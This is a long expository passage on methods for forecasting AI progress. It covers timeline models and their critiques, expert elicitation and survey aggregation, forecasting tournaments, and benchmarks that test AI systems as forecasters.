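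All these figures are self-reported. The laboratories choose what to measure and release, and they have an interest in their products looking powerful. The measures also differ considerably. Code output per person at Anthropic rose about eightfold, while the company's staff estimated a fourfold gain in their productivity and technical workers in a METR survey put theirs at between 1.4 and 2 times. Counting lines of code probably exaggerates the gain most, since AI makes it easy to write more of them.

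An outside test gave a much less impressive result. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and its entrants have cut the training time 33-fold in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and that they made only small contributions. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for a 1% gain. The result doesn't contradict the laboratories' figures, because this is one narrow task on which people had already found most of the easy improvements. But it suggests that a model of AI progress should not treat a fourfold gain in coding as a fourfold gain in research.

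### Simulating the uncertainty

Because many inputs are uncertain, modellers rarely use a single value for each. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the forecaster gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for each input, runs the model and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times. If coding is fully automated by 2030 in 40% of the runs, the model's probability for that event is 40%.

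Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Project's model, ran it with his own ranges for the inputs and got a median date of late 2030 for the automation of coding. In 38% of the runs, better research taste was enough by itself to make each doubling of AI's effect on research faster than the last, but in the median case each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. Lifland's published forecast for the automation of coding is mid-2032, because he adjusts the model's result, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

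In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one input at a time to see which inputs matter most. In the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and changing it can move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives this example and argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this parameter's value. It recommends more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up research.

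But neither technique will expose an equation that is wrong in every run. The best-documented case is the model behind AI 2027, a narrative scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A computational physicist writing as titotal (2025) examined the model's methods and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The model gave about 40% probability to a curve on which the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. All the doublings together then take

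4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. As titotal points out, an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still pass every threshold before the end of 2029. The 10% largely determined the answer, yet the simulation treated it as exactly known.

The model also failed when titotal ran it backwards. Its equation for AI's effect on research implied that progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at between 3% and 30%. titotal also drew six curves through the time-horizon data, each with a plausible reason for trusting some points more than others. Their predictions for the arrival of superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never.

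Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility, and that a forecast has to include important factors even when no data exist to test them. They called their model the "least bad" available. That is a fair reason to publish a model but a poor reason for anyone else to base a decision on it, because a model can be better than its rivals and still be mostly guesswork.

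Lifland's revised version, already under way when the critique appeared, gave the 10% a range and moved the median dates to 2029 and 2030. With Lifland's median values, the December 2025 model reaches a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the original model's date of January 2027. About two of those years come from AI speeding up research less before coding is fully automated. The original model left out diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the rate of progress for ever. Another year comes from including compute for experiments, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from updated parameters. Most of the shift came from rethinking the model rather than from new evidence about AI. By April 2026 the forecasters thought that advances in AI programming tools pointed to a pace closer to their original scenario.

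Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential models of AI progress as rigorously as climate and economic models are tested. In this case, one physicist did the testing in their spare time.

### Comparing actions by changing an input

A government that is considering a limit on compute can run a model twice, with and without the limit, and compare the dates. Take the invented requirement from earlier, 10,000 times today's effective compute, and count from the start of 2027. Without a limit, training compute quadruples every year. With it, training compute only doubles, which halves the growth rate. The table gives the date when effective compute reaches the requirement under three assumptions about software:

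| Assumption about software | No limit | With the limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year regardless of compute | September 2030 | February 2032 | 17 months |
| Its growth rate halves along with that of compute | September 2030 | May 2034 | 44 months |
| AI does the research, r is 1.5 and compute is no constraint | August 2029 | October 2029 | 2 months |

The same limit on compute delays AGI by two months or by nearly four years, depending on how software progress responds to compute. The evidence on this is poor. Cunningham and colleagues report that a study of whether researchers can make up for a lack of experimental compute was inconclusive. They also cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. If developers need ever larger runs to benefit from new algorithms, a limit on compute would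 also slow software progress, making the longer delays more likely. But that finding comes from a period when people did nearly all the research.

A Monte Carlo simulation that weighted the three assumptions equally would give an average delay of 21 months. That average depends entirely on the weights, which are guesses, so it is not a finding about the limit.

The assumptions can also change how actions rank. Suppose the alternative to limiting compute is to keep AI out of AI research, and that human researchers alone would triple software efficiency every year. Under the assumption that AI does the research, keeping it out delays AGI by 13 months, while the compute limit delays it by only two. Under the other assumptions, AI contributes nothing to the research, so keeping it out doesn't delay AGI and the limit is clearly better.

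The strength of the loop also affects how long a government can wait before acting. If it waits to slow development until effective compute is within a factor of ten of the requirement, it then has 11 months to act if software improves steadily, but less than five if AI does the research and r is 1.5.

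## Eliciting probabilities from experts and skilled forecasters

When nobody has measured an input to a model of AI progress, such as the weight to put on rival assumptions about software, someone has to estimate it by judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting such judgements from several people and combining them. It can't supply knowledge that the participants lack, but it records what each of them thought and why.

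### An elicitation from start to finish

Suppose a government is considering whether to prepare for a slowdown, and wants to know how likely AI agents are to cause a very costly accident. The official running the exercise first chooses a panel of people who know different things, such as an engineer who builds AI agents, an insurer who prices cyberattacks, and a superforecaster. If she invited only people who work on AI safety, most of the panel would have taken up that work because they were already worried.

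Next she writes a question with a checkable answer, such as "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will AI agents acting outside their operators' instructions cause an incident with direct losses above $10 billion?" She defines direct losses and names three people who will settle borderline cases.

As in a Delphi exercise, each panellist gives a probability with reasons, reads the others' reasons and answers again. The official may then discover that the panellists have been answering different questions. The engineer might have counted falls in share prices, which the official's definition excludes. Suppose the revised probabilities are 1% from the superforecaster, 5% from the insurer and 30% from the engineer.

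### Combining the answers

The mean of these forecasts is 12% and the median is 5%. A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p). The odds are 1/99, 1/19 and 3/7, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.061, which converts back to a probability of about 5.8%. If the government has said that it will start preparing at 10%, it should start if it uses the mean and wait if it uses either of the other two rules.

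The mean is the right choice if the official believes that one of the three is correct but can't tell which. If each is equally likely to be correct, the probability of the accident is 12%.

The median protects against careless answers. If 95 people out of 100 answer 0.01% and five misread the question and answer 50%, the mean is about 2.5% but the median is still 0.01%. However, a few people with good reason for alarm also have little effect on the median. If the engineer had said 90% because of something only engineers know, the median would still be 5%.

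The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members are all competent and have weighed the evidence differently. It gives the same result whether the official updates the forecasts on new evidence before or after combining them. Suppose there is a near miss of a kind that is four times as likely if a big accident is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, everyone's odds should quadruple, and the official gets 19.6% in either order. With the ordinary mean, she gets 28% if she updates first and 35% if she combines first. But forecasts near zero strongly affect the geometric mean. If the superforecaster moves from 1% to 0.01%, the combined forecast drops from 5.8% to 1.3%, while the ordinary mean hardly changes.

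None of these rules can give an answer higher than the highest individual forecast, which is a mistake when panellists hold separate evidence. If three people start at 50% and each independently finds evidence that takes them to 70%, somebody who knew all three pieces of evidence would be at 93%. Some tournament organisers therefore push the combined forecast away from 50%. Because the choice of rule can change the result so much, the official should choose it before she sees the answers, and publish the individual forecasts too.

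### Surveys, rounds, tests and markets

Organisers can vary almost every step of this procedure.

| Method | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Many people answer once, alone | Covers a whole field | Little thought behind each answer |
| Delphi | Experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again | Exposes misunderstandings | People may move towards the group without good reason |
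| Cooke's method | Experts who do well on test questions count for more | Weights reflect performance | Needs test questions that resemble the real one |
| Tournament | Forecasters compete on accuracy, often in teams | Rewards effort | Cannot score distant events in time |
| Standing panel | The same people answer new questions regularly | Builds a record and shows changes of mind | Members tire or drop out |
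| Prediction market | Traders buy contracts that pay out if the event happens | Reacts quickly to news | Works badly for distant events and catastrophes |

In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a Delphi study with 272 experts. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. "Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. The panel also leaned towards people who study these dangers. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 269 of the 272 had worked on AI risk for at least two years and that only nine came from frontier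 AI companies.

The study also estimated the risks with cost-effective mitigations in place. All 24 estimates fell, but five stayed above 10%. The comparison covers mitigation in general, so a government can't use it to judge a slowdown.

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke set out his method for eliciting probabilities from experts. The organiser mixes the real questions with test questions whose answers she knows and the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below them. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value.

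Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, stray at least as far from the ideal pattern as the expert being scored. An expert with a pattern of 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores 0.97. A second expert, whose ranges are too narrow, scores 0.006 with a pattern of 4, 6, 6 and 4. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by another that is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the second expert scored twice as high for narrowness, the first expert's answers would count about 80 times as much.

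An organiser could apply this to next year's AI models by testing experts on evaluation results they have not seen. It is much harder to apply to AGI, because nobody knows whether the people who do best on such tests are also the best judges of events decades away.

Prediction markets have trouble with distant dates for a different reason. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens should trade at about 30 cents if traders think the event is 30% likely, since anyone who disagrees can profit from the difference. But at 4% interest, a dollar paid in 24 years is worth 39 cents today. A trader who thinks AGI is 50% likely by then should pay only about 20 cents for the contract, unless the market pays interest on deposits. A contract that pays out on human extinction is worthless however likely extinction is, because nobody would be alive to collect.

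Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses points instead of money. Users enter a probability or a range of dates, which they can revise at any time, and the site scores them once the question resolves. Until then, it publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Interest rates don't distort the answers, but forecasters still wait decades for their points on long-range questions. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets, like models based on computing power, put AGI in the 2030s, earlier than the largest expert survey. Some of the difference arises because Metaculus resolves its AGI questions on lists of specific abilities, a standard that is easier to meet than doing everything better than people.

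### Thousands of researchers, two very different dates

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116.

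This is odd, because a machine that is better at every task should also be better at every job, unless a job involves more than its tasks. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the respondents really expect the world to have such machines for several generations without using them to automate all jobs. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But both questions were about feasibility, and the one on occupations asked when they would become automat*able*, so deployment can't explain the gap if respondents followed the wording.

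Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to differences in how the survey presented the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider several particular jobs, which may have made them think of obstacles. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Framing therefore probably explains much of the difference, though some respondents may really believe that jobs demand something a list of tasks leaves out.

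The way questions are framed and answers are combined adds to the uncertainty. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents gave the years by which they expected set probabilities, and others gave probabilities for set years. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves and reads off the year when the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) shows that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. These choices matter most for dates like 2116, which depend largely on the shape of the fitted curve because they lie far beyond the years that many respondents considered.

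A planner can rely a little more on the early end of the range. The survey gave a 10% chance that machines would be better than humans at every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, compared with 69 years for the 50% dates. A government deciding whether to build a verification system now should also care more about the 10% dates.

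AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The date for tasks was 2061 in 2016, so it moved 19 years earlier in eight years. The gap between the two questions has narrowed to 56 years, but it is still too wide to quote either date alone as what researchers believe. The answers were also more than 18 months old on publication and predate most of the AI agents now in use.

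AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and only about 10% replied. If those who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried researchers are. One reader in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) proposed inviting a smaller random sample and paying each person $100 to raise the response rate. The organisers answered that they had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had replied. They also said that the invitation had been vague about the topic, which should limit this kind of bias. The organisers can also compare those who replied with those who didn't on things they can look up, such as seniority or country, but that can't show whether the two groups differ in opinion.

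The survey's figures on catastrophe depended less on wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four differently worded questions about human extinction or something comparable got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. In the latest survey, the general question on extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment got a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, so reporting the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the headline figure. Portfolio also mentions a survey that put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% probability and still worry more about something more likely.

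Despite these fears, respondents disagreed about what to do. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic over the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid people to think about catastrophe for months instead of minutes. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various risks. They made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams, and FRI gave prizes for good written reasons as well as for accuracy. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians:

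| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

About 30 AI experts answered these questions, so their medians depend on few people. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters was still large after four months of argument. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explained only part of it. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked participants to assume AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

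FRI could not check forecasts for 2100 against outcomes, so it scored forecasts beyond 2030 on how well each participant predicted the other participants' answers. This "reciprocal scoring" is based on the idea that someone who understands the arguments well should also be able to predict what thoughtful people will conclude. The participants who did best gave lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they already knew. Reciprocal scoring also rewards knowing the group's opinion even if that opinion is wrong.

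A sounder remedy is to pair each distant question with related ones that resolve within a year or two, and use those to build a track record of accuracy. This works only if near-term accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts, and Hadshar finds little evidence on whether it does.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. Someone used to thinking in whole percentages may write 1% when she means "hardly ever". Organisers can ask for odds, such as 1 in 100,000, and supply familiar rare events for comparison. They can also ask for the probability of each step towards the disaster and multiply the answers. But the comparisons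 may pull answers down, and a list of steps omits any route to disaster that nobody thought of.

### A panel that keeps answering

Since 2025 FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts and the public about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters answer the same questions. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, FRI can see whether they have changed their minds, whereas each AI Impacts survey draws a new set of respondents.

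In spring 2026, LEAP asked participants whether and when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

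The panel's forecast implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, since it gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2100 and places half of that before 2050. Reporting this as "experts expect AGI in 2050" would omit the condition that AGI arrives by 2100. The panel therefore expects AGI later than the AI Impacts respondents, who gave even odds that machines would be better than humans at every task, including physical work, by 2042. The gap probably reflects both who was on each panel and how their forecasts were combined.

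Agreement among panellists is a practical way to settle vague questions. It is badly needed for AGI, because researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers in which 22% said that it does.

But the device can mislead. LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched the world, and the average answer was 23%. FRI at first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But an expert could answer 23% because she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and everyone would recognise it if it happened, or because she is sure it won't happen but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge. FRI corrected the wording after criticism, as recorded in readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. titotal, the critic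 of the AI 2027 model, seems to have played an important part in that criticism.

### Whom to believe

Staff at the leading laboratories see unreleased models and know what their employers will try next, but few of them appear in these samples. AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents them because their companies publish less than they used to. Their views seem to differ from those of academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier laboratories.

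Inside knowledge could explain that, but so could financial interest, since investors pay more for a company that seems close to a transformative product. Employees might also understate risk, because calling the work dangerous invites regulation and questions about why they stay. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews with 12 current and former laboratory employees. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Organisers can let employees answer anonymously and report their forecasts separately from everyone else's. They can also ask employees for facts that others could check, such as the share of research that AI does, which are harder to distort than a probability of doom.

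Superforecasters have less at stake, but their record comes mainly from questions about politics and economics that resolved within about a year. Expertise in AI does not guarantee good forecasts of it either. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) cites an analysis by Armstrong and Sotala that found experts' predictions about AI contradictory and no better than those of non-experts.

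More discussion may not settle the matter. In a later FRI project, sceptics and worried participants each spent 50 to 100 hours on the arguments and hardly converged. Agreeing on what AI can do may help more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%, but the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

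For questions that resolve soon, a government should give most weight to whoever has the best record on similar questions, whatever their profession. Nobody has a record on distant catastrophes, so for those it should keep the experts' and superforecasters' estimates separate and check whether the decision changes between them. For example, if preparing to slow down cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, it would save about 3 million of the eight billion people alive on average using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and 24 million using the experts' 3%. Preparation that costs a few billion dollars looks justified on either estimate. When FRI asked superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, they gave AI the largest share despite their low estimates. Slowing at once would cost far more, so that decision could depend on which estimate the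 government uses. It could also depend on how much the risk falls, and the one tenth used here is invented.

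## Using AI systems as forecasters

A panel of people can answer only a few questions about a strategy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), whereas FutureSearch, a startup that sells AI forecasts, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If AI forecasters are as accurate as people, a government could ask them hundreds of questions about each action it is considering. There is good evidence that they are accurate on short-term questions about ordinary events, but much less evidence that they can accurately predict what an action would change.

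### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that guides it through research. Suppose the question is whether a law requiring outside audits of frontier models will be in force in the United States at the end of 2027. The model first splits this into smaller questions, such as which bills are before Congress and who could block them. It then searches the news and looks for a base rate, such as the share of comparable bills that became law within two years.

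Next, the AI system weighs the evidence. Metaculus instructs its own test bots (automated forecasters) to give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". It also tells them to put extra weight on the status quo.

The program repeats this several times, often with models from different companies, because the answers vary. Suppose five runs give 12%, 15%, 18%, 20% and 45%, the last because one model mistook a state law for a federal one. The median is 18%. Many builders then correct for habitual over- or underconfidence with the formula

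ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

where p is the raw forecast, p′ is the corrected one, and a and b come from results on past questions. If a is 1.5 and b is 0, the 18% becomes 9%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus of its own tests and other research, reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. It estimates that a good forecasting program adds as much accuracy as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

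Some builders also keep their systems' forecasts away from 0% and 100%, so that one misreading can't ruin a season's score. This is sensible in a tournament but dangerous for questions about rare disasters. The system in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) keeps every forecast between 5% and 95%, so it would turn an estimated risk of one in a thousand into 5%, which is fifty times too high.

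In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A system from Preseen, another startup, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The accuracy of these forecasts can't be checked until 2040.

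A government comparing three actions under ten possible responses by rivals, at six dates, would have 180 questions to ask. Asking an AI system all of them at $8 each would cost $1,440, and the government could ask them again every month as the news changed. Human forecasts at $10,000 per question would cost $1.8 million each time.

### ForecastBench

FRI, which organised the persuasion tournament, also runs ForecastBench, which tests AI forecasters on 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half the questions come from data series such as inflation rates, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Because forecasters answer different sets of questions, FRI adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters.

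By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Tests for a difference in accuracy between each system and the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but a difference may still exist.

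The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024 and share no questions with recent systems, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has to compare the two indirectly, through older models that share questions with both. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, complains in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but FRI agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. A comment on FRI's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that FRI was comparing a single model with the median of a whole crowd, which would favour the humans.

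More seriously, systems on the main leaderboard can see the market's forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A system can therefore do well on these questions by staying near the price, but there will usually be no market to copy when a government asks how a rival laboratory would respond to a new law.

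Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and mostly come from data series. Such questions suit a machine that can look up base rates quickly.

### Metaculus tournaments and trading profits

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Ten of the site's professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions in early 2026, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 could not affect the selection. The bot team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored 20 points below.

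The gap has nearly closed, though the test cannot show which team is now better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. In the summer Cup, which ended in September, bots came first, second and fifth. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

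That could mean that the startups' extra techniques add little, or that Liang was lucky. A Cup has only about fifty questions. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, one forecaster always says 70%, and a worse one always says 60%. Over 50 independent questions, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score about 22% of the time. Over 500 questions, that falls to less than 1%. With hundreds of entrants, some of those near the top almost certainly got there by luck.

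The Cup also rewards persistence, because points depend on how long a forecast stays close to the truth. One of Metaculus's own simple bots ranked 33rd against all 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but it also ranked 33rd against only the 54 who had answered most of the questions. The people who enter are also not necessarily the best human forecasters. The 99-question test avoids most of these problems by giving selected teams the same questions and reporting the uncertainty in the result.

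Companies also cite their trading profits. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that a founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch says its $100,000 Kalshi portfolio grew by 6% in about three months. These claims come from companies with a product to sell, and traders who lost money have less reason to talk to reporters. Even real profits may come more from speed than from judgement, since a bot can check hundreds of small markets for mistaken prices every week. Preseen's founder told Alexander that he could not repeat his result because his AI had already taken the easy profits.

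### Questions about what an action would change

All these tests mainly measure how well AI systems predict what will happen, rather than what an action would change. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier FRI had tested AI systems on conditional questions, which are about how likely an outcome is if something else happens. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and did not seem to fully understand the concept. Alexander gives no figures, and newer systems may do better. The experts he spoke to still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and FRI is working on a new benchmark for such questions.

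Causal forecasts are even harder to test, because they predict what an action would cause and only one version of history happens. FRI's solution is to use Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on from both versions.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave AI models a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and asked them about turns 90 to 270, for example whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the nine models it studied most closely had average Brier scores of 0.220 to 0.313. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The average across the nine models was 0.205 for turn 90 and 0.264 for turn 270, so their most distant forecasts were less accurate on average than answering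 50% every time.

Lee and colleagues then either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. All nine models forecast the altered game slightly better, on average, when the question mentioned the change, so they had correctly inferred some of its effects.

A separate run with Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the original questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, but it worsened to 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues infer that the model reacted to the change itself, not just to the word "if". Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, far better than 0.360, so a government choosing between actions would do better to ignore such forecasts.

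AI models also underestimated the chance of bad outcomes. When they gave a civilisation a 10% chance of having less than a certain amount of gold, it ended up with less about half the time at the longest horizons. For a planner worried about disasters, this error matters more than average accuracy.

The experiment tried only two changes, and Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, whereas rival laboratories and governments adapt. It also lacks a useful human baseline, because the ten people in a pilot study did no better as a group than if they had spread their probabilities evenly over the possible answers. Alexander suggests that accuracy may drop by a similar amount from ordinary to causal questions in the game and in the real world, but nobody has checked this. He also notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, which many questions about AI strategy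 depend on.

### Shared errors, leaked answers and conflicts of interest

Consulting more AI forecasters helps little if they all make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n equally accurate, unbiased forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their answers is as useful as averaging

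n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.77, three forecasters are worth 1.2 independent ones, and ten are worth only 1.3. With ρ at 0.2, which is typical of people according to Spiro, ten are worth 3.6.

The 0.77 figure overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two perfect forecasters who both said 70% would have identical errors whatever happened. The models were also old and could not search for news.

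But newer systems have a similar problem. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting startup Mantic, tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models and scored them on 113 questions. The best combination used four different models. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but leaving it out worsened the score most because its forecasts were less like the others'.

Making one model argue with itself doesn't help much. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven 2026) distinguishes a spread of answers from weakly correlated errors, and only weakly correlated errors cancel out. Telling a model to play an optimist and then a pessimist produces a spread, but Metaculus found little or no gain in accuracy from this in two small trials. If a laboratory, its regulator and a foreign government all consult the same few models, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

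When an AI system is tested on past events, its training data may contain the answers, as can happen with benchmarks. The system may also find them in a web page written later. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claims results indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, but the test used ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. Its developers found that 1.65% of search results leaked later information.

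Spiro treated 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models had answered them correctly with near certainty. Without these questions, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242, hardly better than answering 50% every time. Excluding them probably overcorrects, since the rule also removes easy questions that the models got right without leaked answers. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid leakage by asking only about events that have not yet happened.

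AI laboratories also have a financial interest in how their models perform as forecasters. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate towards the costs of entrants in the bot tournaments, according to Metaculus (2026). This interest matters little while real events decide the scores, but much more if a government uses a laboratory's model to forecast the effects of a law restricting that laboratory. The company chooses the training data and which answers to reward, so it could bias such forecasts without intending to.

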